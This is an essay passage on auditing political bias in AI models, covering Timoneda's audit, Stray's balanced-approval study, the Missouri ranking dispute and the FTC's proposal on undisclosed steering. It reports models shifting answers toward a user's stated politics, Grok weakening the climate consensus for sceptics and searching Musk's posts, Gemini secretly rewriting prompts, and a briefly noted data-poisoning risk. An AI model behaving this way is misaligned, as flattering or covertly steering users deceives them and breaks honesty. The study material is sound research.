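All these tests change the request or the question. Joan Timoneda, a political scientist at Purdue University, kept the question the same and changed the person asking it. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports on 7,500 conversations with six models. He preregistered the study by depositing the design publicly before collecting the data, so he could not choose his measures to suit the results.

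In each scripted conversation, the simulated user greeted the assistant and revealed a political view over several turns of small talk. On abortion, the user had one of five identities, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, or revealed none. The user then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for each combination of model, topic and identity. Two judge models scored the resulting 900 abortion answers per model from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The judges excluded refusals from the averages.

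| Model | Refused to take a position | Average stance towards different groups of users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Too few answers for most groups |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

Gemma, a Google model that anyone can download and run, refused all 900 times. Timoneda counts a reply as a refusal whenever the assistant gives no view of its own, even if it discusses the question. Gemma typically answered the first question with a long account of both sides and, when pressed, said that the question had no objective answer. This is good behaviour by the standard of professional reticence that Anthropic sets for Claude, and a user would learn a fair amount from it. Gemma also treated every group alike.

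GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position, and its position changed with the user's politics. It told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strongly conservative users a compromise. Each group got an answer closer to its own opinion, but only the liberals got clear agreement. Grok leaned the other way, agreeing almost completely with strongly conservative users and giving strongly liberal users an answer slightly on the restrictive side of the middle.

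Claude had the strangest result, taking a position on abortion in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but only about 3% of its answers to everyone else. It is hard to say whom this favours, because some of those conservatives got a case for legal abortion and others a case against it, and a user might prefer either a frank opinion or a balanced summary. But Claude followed Anthropic's rule of reticence much less reliably with strongly conservative users. On Catalan independence, the study's other contested topic, Claude declined to take a position 96% of the time, with no difference between the sides.

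These are failures by Fisher and colleagues' standard of uniform neutrality. An ordinary paired-prompt test can't detect them, because the person sending the requests reveals nothing about themselves. Users can't detect them either, since each sees only their own conversation.

Some models also showed a leaning before the user asked a direct question. DeepSeek declined most of the direct questions, but only after replying to four statements of the user's views. The judges scored its replies to the fourth statement at 2.9 for strongly conservative users and 6.9 for strongly liberal ones. DeepSeek would appear mostly silent in a test that counted only responses to the direct question.

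Timoneda included topics on which he expected no restraint. All six models moved towards users' stated opinions on pineapple on pizza. All six condemned Nazism to sympathetic and neutral users alike. Most held to the scientific consensus on climate change with everyone, but Grok averaged 6.8 out of 10 with strong sceptics, compared with 9.6 when the user had revealed nothing.

Timoneda concludes from the pizza answers that political restraint is "a policy, not a missing capacity". His claim that no capacity is missing is well supported, but calling the restraint a policy depends on his broad meaning of the word, which includes behaviour that emerges in training without anyone choosing it. He says the study identifies behaviour and not intent, so it can't show that Anthropic decided to engage with conservatives, or that xAI decided to agree with them.

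The study was also limited to English, and to models reached through developer interfaces or local copies instead of the consumer apps. The two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were among the models tested, though the main results held when Timoneda used either judge alone. Claude took so few positions on abortion that its apparent tendency to move towards the user could result from which questions it answered. This problem does not affect the gap in how often it answered.

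### When the two requests are not really alike

A paired-prompt test assumes that the two requests deserve equal treatment, and sometimes they don't. "Argue that the 2020 election was stolen" and "Argue that the 2020 election was fair" have the same form, but the evidence supports only the second claim. If an assistant writes a longer and more confident essay for the second, the gap reflects the evidence, but the researcher may report it as bias. Training a model to close that gap would produce false balance.

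Abortion law is a better subject for the test because the two sides disagree mainly about values. Many other pairs involve disputes about both values and facts. Essays for stricter and looser immigration limits both rest partly on claims about wages and crime, and the research may support one side's claims better than the other's. It seems best to report results by topic so that readers can discount the pairs they consider mismatched. Timoneda set his targets in advance, choosing a neutral range in the middle of the scale for abortion and the top of the scale for climate change. Critics can therefore see which targets they disagree with, though setting them in advance doesn't make them right.

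OpenAI's five versions of a question are matched more loosely. On family values, one slanted question is how people who distrust women's reproductive choices can claim to support families, and its counterpart is why the media opposes women having children young. These are different questions with different answers. OpenAI reports that charged liberal questions affect the models' answers more than charged conservative ones. This may reflect a leaning in the models, but the liberal questions may also have been worded more provocatively.

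Results can depend as much on the type of test as on the model. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* compared seven chatbots using political quizzes, a common approach. But Timoneda cites research in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. A quiz can reveal a leaning, but it forces a choice the assistant might never make in ordinary use, and it doesn't show whether the assistant would give the student a worse essay.

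### Graders with opinions

The person or model judging whether two essays are equally good may prefer one side's arguments. A grader that finds the case for looser abortion law more convincing may give a weak essay on that side the same mark as a strong essay on the other, so a slanted assistant would pass the test.

Anthropic compared its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two other models. The grader agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the even-handedness judgements and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time. Anthropic takes this as evidence that models are more consistent than people. That is true, but consistent graders can still be unfair, since two models that learned from much the same text could share a slant and so agree about nearly everything. And when a liberal and a conservative disagree about an essay, both may be noticing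 something real.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check of 250 prompts in which GPT-5 graded more leniently than Claude. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one reply said only that the issue was complex and people held different views. Claude marked such pairs down because one user got an essay and the other got almost nothing. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, so its score of 66% depends considerably on which model graded it. Claude's stricter standard seems right, since a vague reply is a deflection.

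In Timoneda's study, a human coder checked 700 of the judges' classifications, and 78% of the coder's scores were within one point of the judges' on the ten-point scale. That is close enough to establish that DeepSeek's answers ranged from near 0 to above 8, but not to establish a difference of half a point. A stronger check would use graders from both political sides and report their scores separately, which would also show whether people who disagree politically can approve of the same answer.

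### Equal refusals

A paired-prompt test does not measure whether an assistant's behavior affects both sides equally. An assistant that refuses every request passes the simplest version of the test because it treats both sides the same, even if its refusals burden one side far more.

Anthropic deals with the simplest form of the problem by requiring both replies to be helpful, so two refusals don't count as even-handed. But it has also trained Claude not to generate rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". A cautious model could apply that to any persuasive essay and refuse both the student and the classmate. Mythos 5.1's results improved on requests to convince the user, among other kinds, which suggests that Anthropic has been moving away from this caution.

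### Providers as their own examiners

The most detailed tests come from the companies that make the models. Each company chooses the questions, grader, settings and date, and can withhold an embarrassing result. Even without bad faith, a team that believes its model is fair will tend to think of questions the model handles fairly.

Training makes the problem worse, because once a company trains a model towards a standard, the model's score on that standard can rise faster than its behaviour improves elsewhere. OpenAI says it built its evaluation to "test and train" its models, and Anthropic rewards Claude in training for replies that fit traits such as never being identifiable as conservative or liberal. Claude's rise from 94% to 99% in a year may be a real improvement, but Anthropic's own test can't rule out that Claude has only become good at Anthropic's kind of question. The 2025 test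 covered only single replies to short prompts, so it did not include the kind of conversation that produced Timoneda's result for Claude on abortion.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic did not crudely favour its own model. In its published results, two competitors scored nominally higher than Claude. Anthropic also released its questions and its grader's instructions, so anyone who suspects that it chose easy topics can read the questions, swap the grader and run the test again. Eleven days after publication, Anthropic corrected one figure, the share of Sonnet 4.5's replies that acknowledged opposing views, from 28% to 35%.

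OpenAI's post gives sample questions and a simplified version of the grader's instructions. Outsiders can use these to build a similar test, but they can't rerun OpenAI's own test to check the 30% improvement.

Publishing test questions can inflate later scores, because the questions can end up in training data. An outside body could avoid this by publishing its method and some examples while keeping a fresh set of questions private. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was working with three outside groups, including The Future of Free Speech, on a broader review of its models' behaviour. Such a review will be more convincing if the groups can choose their own questions and publish whatever they find.

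The tests also need to be repeated with every release. Timoneda compared conversations he had saved from Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3's answers in July. When the older model took a position on abortion, it agreed strongly with users on both sides. The newer one still agreed with conservatives but had stopped agreeing with liberals. If he had counted refusals as neutral, the average stance would have moved only from 5.1 to 4.7. Grok 3 is no longer available, so it can't be tested now. He proposes that developers report four figures per topic for each new model: how many users get an answer, whether getting one depends on their politics, whether its content does, and what a refusal conveys.

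## Which questions an assistant should leave open

Timoneda wanted models to stay near the middle of the scale on abortion and at the top of it on climate change, so he had already decided that the first question was open and the second was closed. Anyone who accuses a provider of imposing a viewpoint also has to decide whether the question is open. An assistant that tells everyone the earth is round doesn't impose a viewpoint, because the question is not seriously contested.

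The three main ways to decide whether a question is open are to look at the evidence, at how many people disagree, and at which answers people on opposing sides will accept.

### The evidence test

Teachers had to decide which questions to leave open long before AI companies did. Michael Hand, a philosopher of education, distinguishes directive teaching, which aims to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false, from non-directive teaching, which aims only to help them understand the arguments. To choose between the two, he uses a test from the philosopher Robert Dearden, under which a question is open when people can hold contrary views on it without going against reason.

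In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, Hand applies the test to moral standards. He holds that the case for keeping promises is decisive, so teachers should try to persuade pupils of it. The arguments about eating meat are inconclusive, so teachers should explain them and let pupils decide.

Hand also explains why it is wrong to push one answer to an open question. He defines indoctrination as getting people to believe something on a basis other than evidence and argument. If the evidence is inconclusive, reason alone won't reliably lead people to one answer, so a teacher who is determined to get them there needs some manipulation or emotional pressure. An assistant can convince a user that the earth is round by showing them the evidence, but to persuade most users that abortion law should be stricter, it would probably have to leave out good opposing arguments or rely on users'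 trust in it.

The obvious objection is that somebody has to judge what is contrary to reason. In *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue* (2007), Hand concluded that moral objections to homosexuality are rationally indefensible. According to Aldridge's *Reading Task* (2026), a study guide to the article, he considered three arguments that homosexual acts are wrong and rejected all of them. In his view, schools should therefore teach that such acts are morally acceptable. Many religious believers think they have good reasons for the opposite view. Even a reader who agrees with Hand might hesitate to let a company settle moral questions this way for all its users, especially if its staff mostly share one outlook.

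Other philosophers of education have resisted the test or narrowed it. Sowey and Lockrobin (2020), in *Against directive teaching in the moral CoI*, caution teachers against endorsing any particular justification for a moral standard. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, rejects Hand's two main arguments for the test but would keep it for "momentous propositions", where a false belief has serious consequences. Under this narrower test, an assistant should be firm about whether two medicines are dangerous together, but need not be equally firm about everything its provider feels sure of. Someone still has to judge which consequences are serious, but people with different politics can usually agree on cases like poisoning.

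Hand also considered a political test, which would close only questions that the state's public values settle, such as whether people have basic rights. He rejected it because schools rightly encourage healthy eating, even though the state should not force anyone to eat well. Applying the test to a global assistant would also require choosing which state's values to use.

### The disagreement test and false balance

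Under the disagreement test, a question is open when many people dispute it. A provider could apply this test using opinion surveys, without calling anyone unreasonable. The test also suits one purpose of political education, which is to prepare students for the debates their society is actually having, even if some of the positions are irrational. Tillson cites Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, who defend a "politically authentic" criterion for some political issues on these grounds.

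In Aldridge's summary, Hand replies that mere disagreement "lets in too much", since some people deny that the world is round. Requiring many dissenters would exclude belief in a flat earth, but not every false belief. Many parents believe that childhood vaccines cause autism, although large studies have found no link. Their number is a good reason for an assistant to answer them carefully and politely, but it has no bearing on whether they are right.

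Anyone who can manufacture a dispute can also exploit the test. Stray warns that an adversary could make a model treat a position as much more widely held than it is, perhaps by poisoning its training data. A campaign could also create a dispute, more slowly, by recruiting real believers.

Treating every disputed fact as open leads to false balance, which means presenting two sides as about equally well supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Suppose 48 of 50 good studies find no link between a vaccine and a disease, and an assistant gives one paragraph to those 48 and an equally long one to the other two. Every sentence may be accurate, but a reader who knows nothing else will probably conclude that scientists are divided. Hand makes a similar complaint about ethics, calling it "tantamount to deception" to present well-justified moral standards as matters of reasonable disagreement.

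An assistant can avoid false balance without pretending that nobody disagrees. It could say that many parents worry about vaccines and autism, explain where the worry came from, and report that large studies found no link. Stray would sometimes go further. He thinks constant hedging about the shape of the earth would be tiresome, but he would include the best flat-earth arguments for a user who believes them, hoping that the arguments for a round earth prove more convincing. This changes which arguments the user sees, but it shouldn't change how the assistant describes the evidence. In Timoneda's audit, Grok did change its description, giving climate sceptics a weaker version of the scientific consensus.

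A provider can also make the opposite mistake and present an open question as settled. This becomes more likely the more the provider fears false balance, because its staff may start to see their own side of a moral dispute as simply correct.

Many political questions are partly about facts and partly about values. Whether the minimum wage should rise depends on how many jobs a rise would eliminate, which researchers can study. It also depends on how many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for better pay, which research can't settle. It seems best to use the evidence test for the facts and the disagreement test for the values. A company has no special authority on values, so widespread disagreement about them is a good reason for it to leave the question open.

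The drawback of this division is that a provider relying on current opinion will sometimes be even-handed about something later generations find appalling. In the United States in 1850, an assistant that followed the disagreement test would have treated slavery as an open question, whereas Hand's test would have closed it if the judges had reasoned well. Letting a few companies close moral questions on their own authority still seems worse, because they could make equally bad mistakes and their users would hear less from anyone who disagreed.

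### The approval test

Stray's standard of maximum equal approval is a third approach. To apply it, he would survey people on each side of a dispute and ask whether an answer fairly represents their view, given that it may also represent other views. He compares this to the test in Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which is whether the main parties to a dispute can agree that an article presents their views accurately.

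This test of answers also suggests a test of questions. An assistant should treat a question as open, and cover more than one view, if each direct answer satisfies only one side. The question is closed if people on every side accept the same direct answer.

Stray asked a small Llama model several times whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. One reply concluded that it was not, another that the evidence suggested it might be, and a third gave arguments for and against. He expects the third to come closest to equal approval from both sides, though he did not survey anyone. He accepts that even the best possible answer to such a bitter question might win only 20% approval from each side.

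Stray argues that people with opposing views deserve equal respect, though he does not claim that their views are equally good. He also argues that excluding a faction from ordinary politics can push it towards cruder methods. These are good reasons to listen to people who are wrong about a fact, but they don't require an assistant to leave the fact open.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a two-step calculation that uses an answer's approval scores from the two sides.

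1. Discard an answer if some other answer does better with one side and at least as well with the other. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier.
2. From those, choose the answer with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|.

The first step prevents a provider from winning with an evasive reply that both sides dislike equally. Such a reply has no gap, but the first step eliminates it if both sides prefer another answer.

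### The evaluation of May 2026

The researchers tested this definition on 20 American issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They chose disputes about values, such as whether to support carbon taxes, and left out purely factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly slanted towards either side.

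Each question received eight answers. Five were the default replies of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, one from each side's perspective and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence on trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each gave their position on four issues and read one answer about each issue without knowing which model had written it. They then rated their agreement with seven statements about each answer, which produced 208,152 ratings. The main statement was "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted the replies to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), so 0.5 is the midpoint and 0.75 means "agree".

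| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Share of issues where it came closest to maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
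| GPT, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

People who disagreed about an issue often agreed about what made a good answer. On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers reached 0.70 with both sides on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, but agreement was harder to reach on abortion and healthcare. Approval was moderate overall. Balanced answers averaged between the midpoint and "agree", and even people who read the case for their own side averaged only about "agree".

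In the table, liberals and conservatives rated Grok's default answers almost equally on average, but both groups rated them lower than the balanced answers. Their ratings also differed widely by topic. Conservatives liked Grok's answers on deportation and taxing the wealthy more than liberals did, while liberals preferred its answers on abortion and affirmative action more than conservatives did. On average, liberals rated the other four models' default answers higher than conservatives did.

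Balanced answers reduced approval less than a provider might fear. On average, participants rated the balanced answer less than 10% lower than one that argued only for their side. But conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on cutting police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these large drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers by writing, "There are not two sides of this coin". Approval might fall further in ordinary use, because the participants were rating replies to other people's questions and had less reason to want a verdict.

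Participants rated an answer that argued only for their side about as fair as the balanced answer, with an average difference of at most 2%. One side's approval is therefore very weak evidence that an answer is fair, which is a good reason to require approval from both.

In an earlier study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked people about slant instead of approval. They collected 180,126 assessments from 10,007 Americans, who compared pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford's Graduate School of Business reports that people saw nearly all the models' responses as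 left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

Westwood and his co-authors also gave models a short instruction to take a neutral stance. The answers became more ambivalent, users perceived them as more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025).

Democrats' perceptions are the most persuasive part of this evidence, because Democrats had little reason to complain about a lean in their own favour. But perceived slant is not always a fault. The researchers caution that people can see accurate information as political. A refusal would also score well on their measure, because it favours neither party.

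### Where equal approval can fail

The approval test is least reliable on questions of fact. Suppose an accurate answer about vaccines and autism scores 0.85 with people who trust vaccines and 0.35 with people who fear them, while an answer that gives each view a paragraph scores 0.55 with both groups. Neither answer scores higher with both groups, so the first step keeps the two of them. The second step then chooses the falsely balanced answer because the groups approve of it equally.

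Stray and colleagues expect this to happen less than critics fear, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side and so lower the approval of any answer that contains them. Their reasoning is plausible when the truth is easy to check, but when one side sincerely believes a falsehood, its members will also object to the accurate correction. The researchers leave the question to future work, and their evaluation can't answer it because they excluded purely factual disputes.

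The approval test also needs a list of sides, and Stray and colleagues propose to make one partly by counting people. Under one method they describe, a provider that wants to represent k positions must represent any cohesive group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. With four positions, that means any such group of a quarter or more, however bad its evidence. The approval test therefore relies on the disagreement test to determine whom to ask. Once a group is on the list, its approval counts as much as that of a much larger group, so a small change in the threshold could greatly change the result. Stray and colleagues allow some exceptions, such as incitement to imminent violence.

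The results also come from only one country, and Americans' approval of a balanced answer on gun control is weak evidence of what Brazilians would accept. Stray mentions research in which models gave different answers about who owns Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory disputed between Armenia and Azerbaijan, depending on the language of the question. Surveying each country separately could reproduce that problem, because each population might approve of an answer that favours its own side. Surveying both together would avoid this, but the provider would first have to recognise that the dispute crosses a border.

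Approved answers can also be dull. Participants who disliked a response complained of generic talking points, oversimplification, and cost-benefit analysis of moral problems, which some found dehumanising. They praised the balanced answers for clarity less often than the models' default answers, but also disliked the balanced answers less often. A format that offends few people is a sensible default for a company with a huge audience, but someone who has already read the arguments on both sides may reasonably want more than another summary.

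### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

In June 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group, asked six chatbots to rank the five most recent presidents by their records on antisemitism. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI ranked Donald Trump last. Grok and DeepSeek ranked him first, and Microsoft's Copilot declined to rank anyone.

The next month Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, threatened to investigate OpenAI over ChatGPT's answer. His office also wrote to Google, Meta and Microsoft. His office's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, called the ranking "a straightforward historical question" and suggested that misleading answers might break the state's consumer protection law. In his letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) wrote that Copilot had ranked Trump last, although according to the test he cited, Copilot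 had refused to answer.

Many of the facts behind the ranking are settled. Bailey pointed out that Trump moved the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, signed the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and has Jewish family members. Trump also dined with the antisemite Nick Fuentes, used the slur "shylock" about bankers, and accused Jews who vote for Democrats of disloyalty. ChatGPT cited all three when a Jewish news agency asked it for the same ranking, according to JTA's *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*. Both lists can be accurate, and an assistant that gave only one would be steering the user.

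Some of the chatbots' answers had faults that don't depend on anyone's politics. Several mentioned Trump's remark about "very fine people on both sides" after the 2017 rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. He also said that he did not mean the neo-Nazis and white nationalists, and he condemned them. An answer that omits this is misleading. Meta AI's answer placed Joe Biden first but included a disclaimer that its search results contained no direct information about his stance. It also marked Trump down for threatening Harvard's tax exemption over antisemitism. MRC Free Speech America reasonably objected that this was a criticism of his use of power, not of his opposition to antisemitism.

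Even with every fact correct, the order would depend on values. Somebody has to decide whether policy towards Israel is part of a president's record on antisemitism, and how much weight to give it compared with his words and the people he meets. Suppose two imaginary presidents have these scores out of ten.

| | Policy | Public conduct |
|---|---|---|
| President A | 9 | 3 |
| President B | 6 | 7 |

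If policy has weight w and conduct has weight 1 − w, A's total is 3 + 6w and B's is 7 − w. A ranks higher when w is more than 4/7, or about 57%. Two people who accept every score but weigh policy differently can therefore reach opposite rankings without either making a factual mistake.

The overall ranking is open under both the evidence test and the disagreement test, although most of the facts that go into it are not. Bailey was therefore wrong to treat ChatGPT's order as a plain error about history. An assistant that gives its own order as the answer also presents a contested judgement as a fact, whether it puts Trump first or last. Even if ChatGPT did this, it wouldn't show that OpenAI chose the result, because MRC Free Speech America reported a single set of answers and a model's reply to the same question can vary.

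In his letter to Microsoft, Bailey also asked whether the company's practices had a "disparate effect" on anyone because of their political affiliation. This demands neutrality of effect, which no honest assistant could achieve, because an accurate account of what politicians have said will hurt some of them more than others.

FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, reports in *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* that no lawsuit followed. FIRE objected that the threat itself put pressure on OpenAI to change its answers. It also noted that Bailey had represented Missouri in a case against the Biden administration over similar pressure on social media companies. If OpenAI had moved Trump up the list to avoid an investigation, it would have answered a contested question the way an official preferred.

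An assistant asked to rank presidents could give a ranking, which is what the user wants and is quick to read. But unless it states its criteria, the user can't tell how much of the order comes from facts and how much from the weight given to each criterion. The assistant could also decline, as Copilot did, though Microsoft still received a letter. Declining favours no president, but it withholds many facts that people on both sides would accept.

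The third option is for the assistant to explain the criteria, setting out each president's policies, statements and other conduct, and then how the ranking changes with the weight given to each. Choosing the criteria still takes judgement, and the reply would be longer than some users want. People on both sides would probably prefer it to a bare ranking, though nobody has surveyed them. If the user then said that policy should count for most, the assistant could rank the presidents on that basis, and the user would have made the contested choice of how to weigh the criteria.

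## Hidden aims and announced limits

When an assistant states its criteria before ranking the presidents, users can see where someone's judgement entered the answer. The disclosure test applies the same standard of openness to everything a provider does to its assistant's output. A provider passes if users can tell that a limit or an aim has changed a reply, early enough to do something about it. Openly refusing to write a student's essay passes, because the student knows to look for help elsewhere, but deliberately writing a weak one without warning fails, because the student will probably hand it in.

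Outsiders can apply this test by comparing what the provider does with what it tells people. They don't need to know why the provider made a rule, or agree on whether abortion is an open question. The comparison is hard in practice because a company that hides an instruction usually hides the evidence too. The best-known cases came to light because something went wrong in public.

### Google's images and Grok's instructions

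In February 2024 Google let Gemini users generate images of people. Users who asked for a German soldier in 1943 got Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms, and requests for America's founders produced similar results. Google employees told the website Pirate Wires that a second, smaller model rewrote requests before they reached the image generator, so that "auto mechanic" became several mechanics of different ethnicities. Users saw only the images, not any rewritten requests. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior executive, wrote that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had overlooked cases "that should clearly not show a range".

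The aim was reasonable for some requests. If someone asks for "a doctor" with no other details, the software has to pick the doctor's sex and ethnicity, and an uncorrected model tends to draw whatever is most common in its training pictures. But people disagree about whether and how to correct for that, and Google made the decision without telling users it was changing their prompts.

OpenAI had handled nearly the same problem more openly in July 2022. It announced that its image generator, DALL-E 2, would vary the people it drew when a request left out race and gender, and gave "firefighter" as an example. The company didn't explain the mechanism, but anyone who had read the announcement knew they could avoid the effect by specifying race and gender.

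On 14 May 2025 Grok, the assistant xAI runs on Elon Musk's social network X, began answering questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk had promoted. xAI said somebody had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

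Users noticed the change because it was so clumsy. They would have had much less reason to suspect anything if it had affected only replies to questions about South Africa. Quieter changes do happen. According to Penn Mediated's *LLM Civic Discourse Convening Topic Primer*, long-term monitoring has found AI companies making unannounced choices about what their models will say on politically important topics.

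In July 2025, soon after xAI released Grok 4, users asked it for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine. It searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict and answered "Israel". The programmer Simon Willison repeated the test and found nothing in the system prompt that told Grok to consult Musk. xAI said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it looked for those of its company and owner. xAI then changed the prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis.

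If that is right, xAI had no hidden rule to announce. But anyone who read only the one-word answer may have been getting Musk's opinion under Grok's name. Users found out because Grok shows its searches along with its reasoning. Publishing the system prompt would have exposed the May instruction but not the July searches.

### The rules for what the government buys

President Trump cited the Google images in his executive order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order covers only language models that federal agencies buy. Those models must be truthful, and their developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into outputs unless the user prompted them or can readily find out about them.

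The exception is close to the disclosure test. A one-sided abortion essay passes if the student asked for one side, and a general slant passes if the provider tells people about it. Vendors can meet the requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three American digital-rights groups, regard this option as one of the order's better ideas.

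On 11 December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to carry out the order, and kept the exception for judgements that users prompt or can readily see. Agencies must obtain basic documents from each supplier, including its usage policy and a summary of the model, and must give their staff a way to report outputs that break the rules. They can also ask for more, such as details of the system prompt and the results of bias tests.

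"Readily accessible" is a fairly low standard. An official who uses an assistant to summarise letters from the public is unlikely to read the supplier's documentation first, so a slant described there could still mislead her. The order also takes its own position on what counts as ideology. Public Knowledge and its partners point out that it names particular ideas as objectionable, including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". They accept that the government may well be free to do this as a customer, because it can generally choose what speech to buy, but they object to applying the same list to products that everyone else uses.

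### The Federal Trade Commission's argument

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, oversees products for the general public. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The FTC (2026) said that companies that distort outputs to achieve "undisclosed ideological objectives" could be breaking the law against deceptive business practices. Trump had ordered the statement in December 2025, with state AI laws such as Colorado's as a main target.

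Under the FTC's long-standing test, a company deceives people if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects the consumer's decisions. The law firm summary Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* traces how the FTC gets from this test to an AI company's training choices:

1. AI companies market their systems, explicitly or by implication, as tools that give the best output that technology and resources allow.
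2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect a system to pursue the aim they give it, which usually means giving accurate answers.
3. Some companies may deliberately steer outputs towards another aim and not mention it.
4. Such a company is probably deceiving its customers, whatever its reason for steering.
5. It can avoid the deception by telling customers, clearly and conspicuously, that its system puts other aims ahead of their requests.

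The notice has to be hard to miss. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that a line in the terms of service would not be enough, and that a notice shown once and then left only in the small print probably wouldn't be either. The more a product departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. A supplier could therefore satisfy the government's purchasing rules with a technical document and still not give the public the notice the FTC wants.

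Many of the FTC's examples concern aims associated with the left. In one, a company trains its model to correct what the developers see as "historical injustices" in the facts. In another, a company puts equity ahead of accuracy to avoid liability under Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. But the FTC also warns in the draft that companies may face "public pressure to surreptitiously avoid politically inflammatory outputs". *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), which quotes this passage, comes from a technology policy think tank that opposes the proposal.

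This warning could apply even to a company with no political motive. Suppose a provider tires of complaints about abortion and secretly trains its assistant to write bland essays for both sides. It has treated the student and the classmate alike, and for a neutral reason. But both asked for a persuasive essay, and if they took the weakened version for the assistant's best work, the provider misled them. A company that says it only wants to avoid controversy can therefore cross the FTC's line if it doesn't tell users about the limit.

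Openly refusing to write an essay would be much safer than secretly weakening it, because users would know that the assistant had withheld its help. Google's 2024 limits on election questions would mostly be acceptable too, because Google announced them beforehand and Gemini visibly declined to answer. Gemini's early stock message, that it was still learning how to answer, was less candid because it made a company policy sound like a lack of ability.

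The FTC treats a company's motives as irrelevant, but it does consider whether the company steered its model on purpose. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, explains that errors caused by the technology's limits generally don't count as deception. A slant that came from graders' unnoticed tastes therefore probably wouldn't count. The refusals to write flyers against authoritarian rulers might not count either, if nobody chose that pattern, although the Oversight Board complained that users had little transparency about it either way. It is less clear how the FTC would treat a company that measured an accidental slant and could have fixed it, but advertised the product unchanged.

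The FTC admits in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw". It is sure only that a company crosses the line when it forces a system to put a single ideological aim above everything else. Few providers do anything so extreme, and the footnote doesn't help a provider that has only toned down its essays on a few subjects.

The proposal is also weak as law. BCLP's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026), another law firm's analysis, calls a policy statement the least binding instrument the FTC has and notes that all but one of the proposal's examples are hypothetical. The one real example involved a company that exaggerated how well its AI could replace customer-service staff, which is ordinary false advertising. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial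 Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal at the end of August 2026, a month after the comment period closed.

### Slogans, expectations and evidence

Supporters of the FTC's approach point to how much people now depend on assistants. FDD, a Washington think tank, argues in its comment *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI answers becomes a consumer-protection issue when people use them for legal, financial and medical questions. America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency* calls for companies to disclose the values and behavioural aims they build in, so that markets can work and parents can choose. These are good arguments for disclosure. Public Knowledge and its partners also want more transparency, but like most other critics, they dispute the FTC's legal theory and its fitness to judge.

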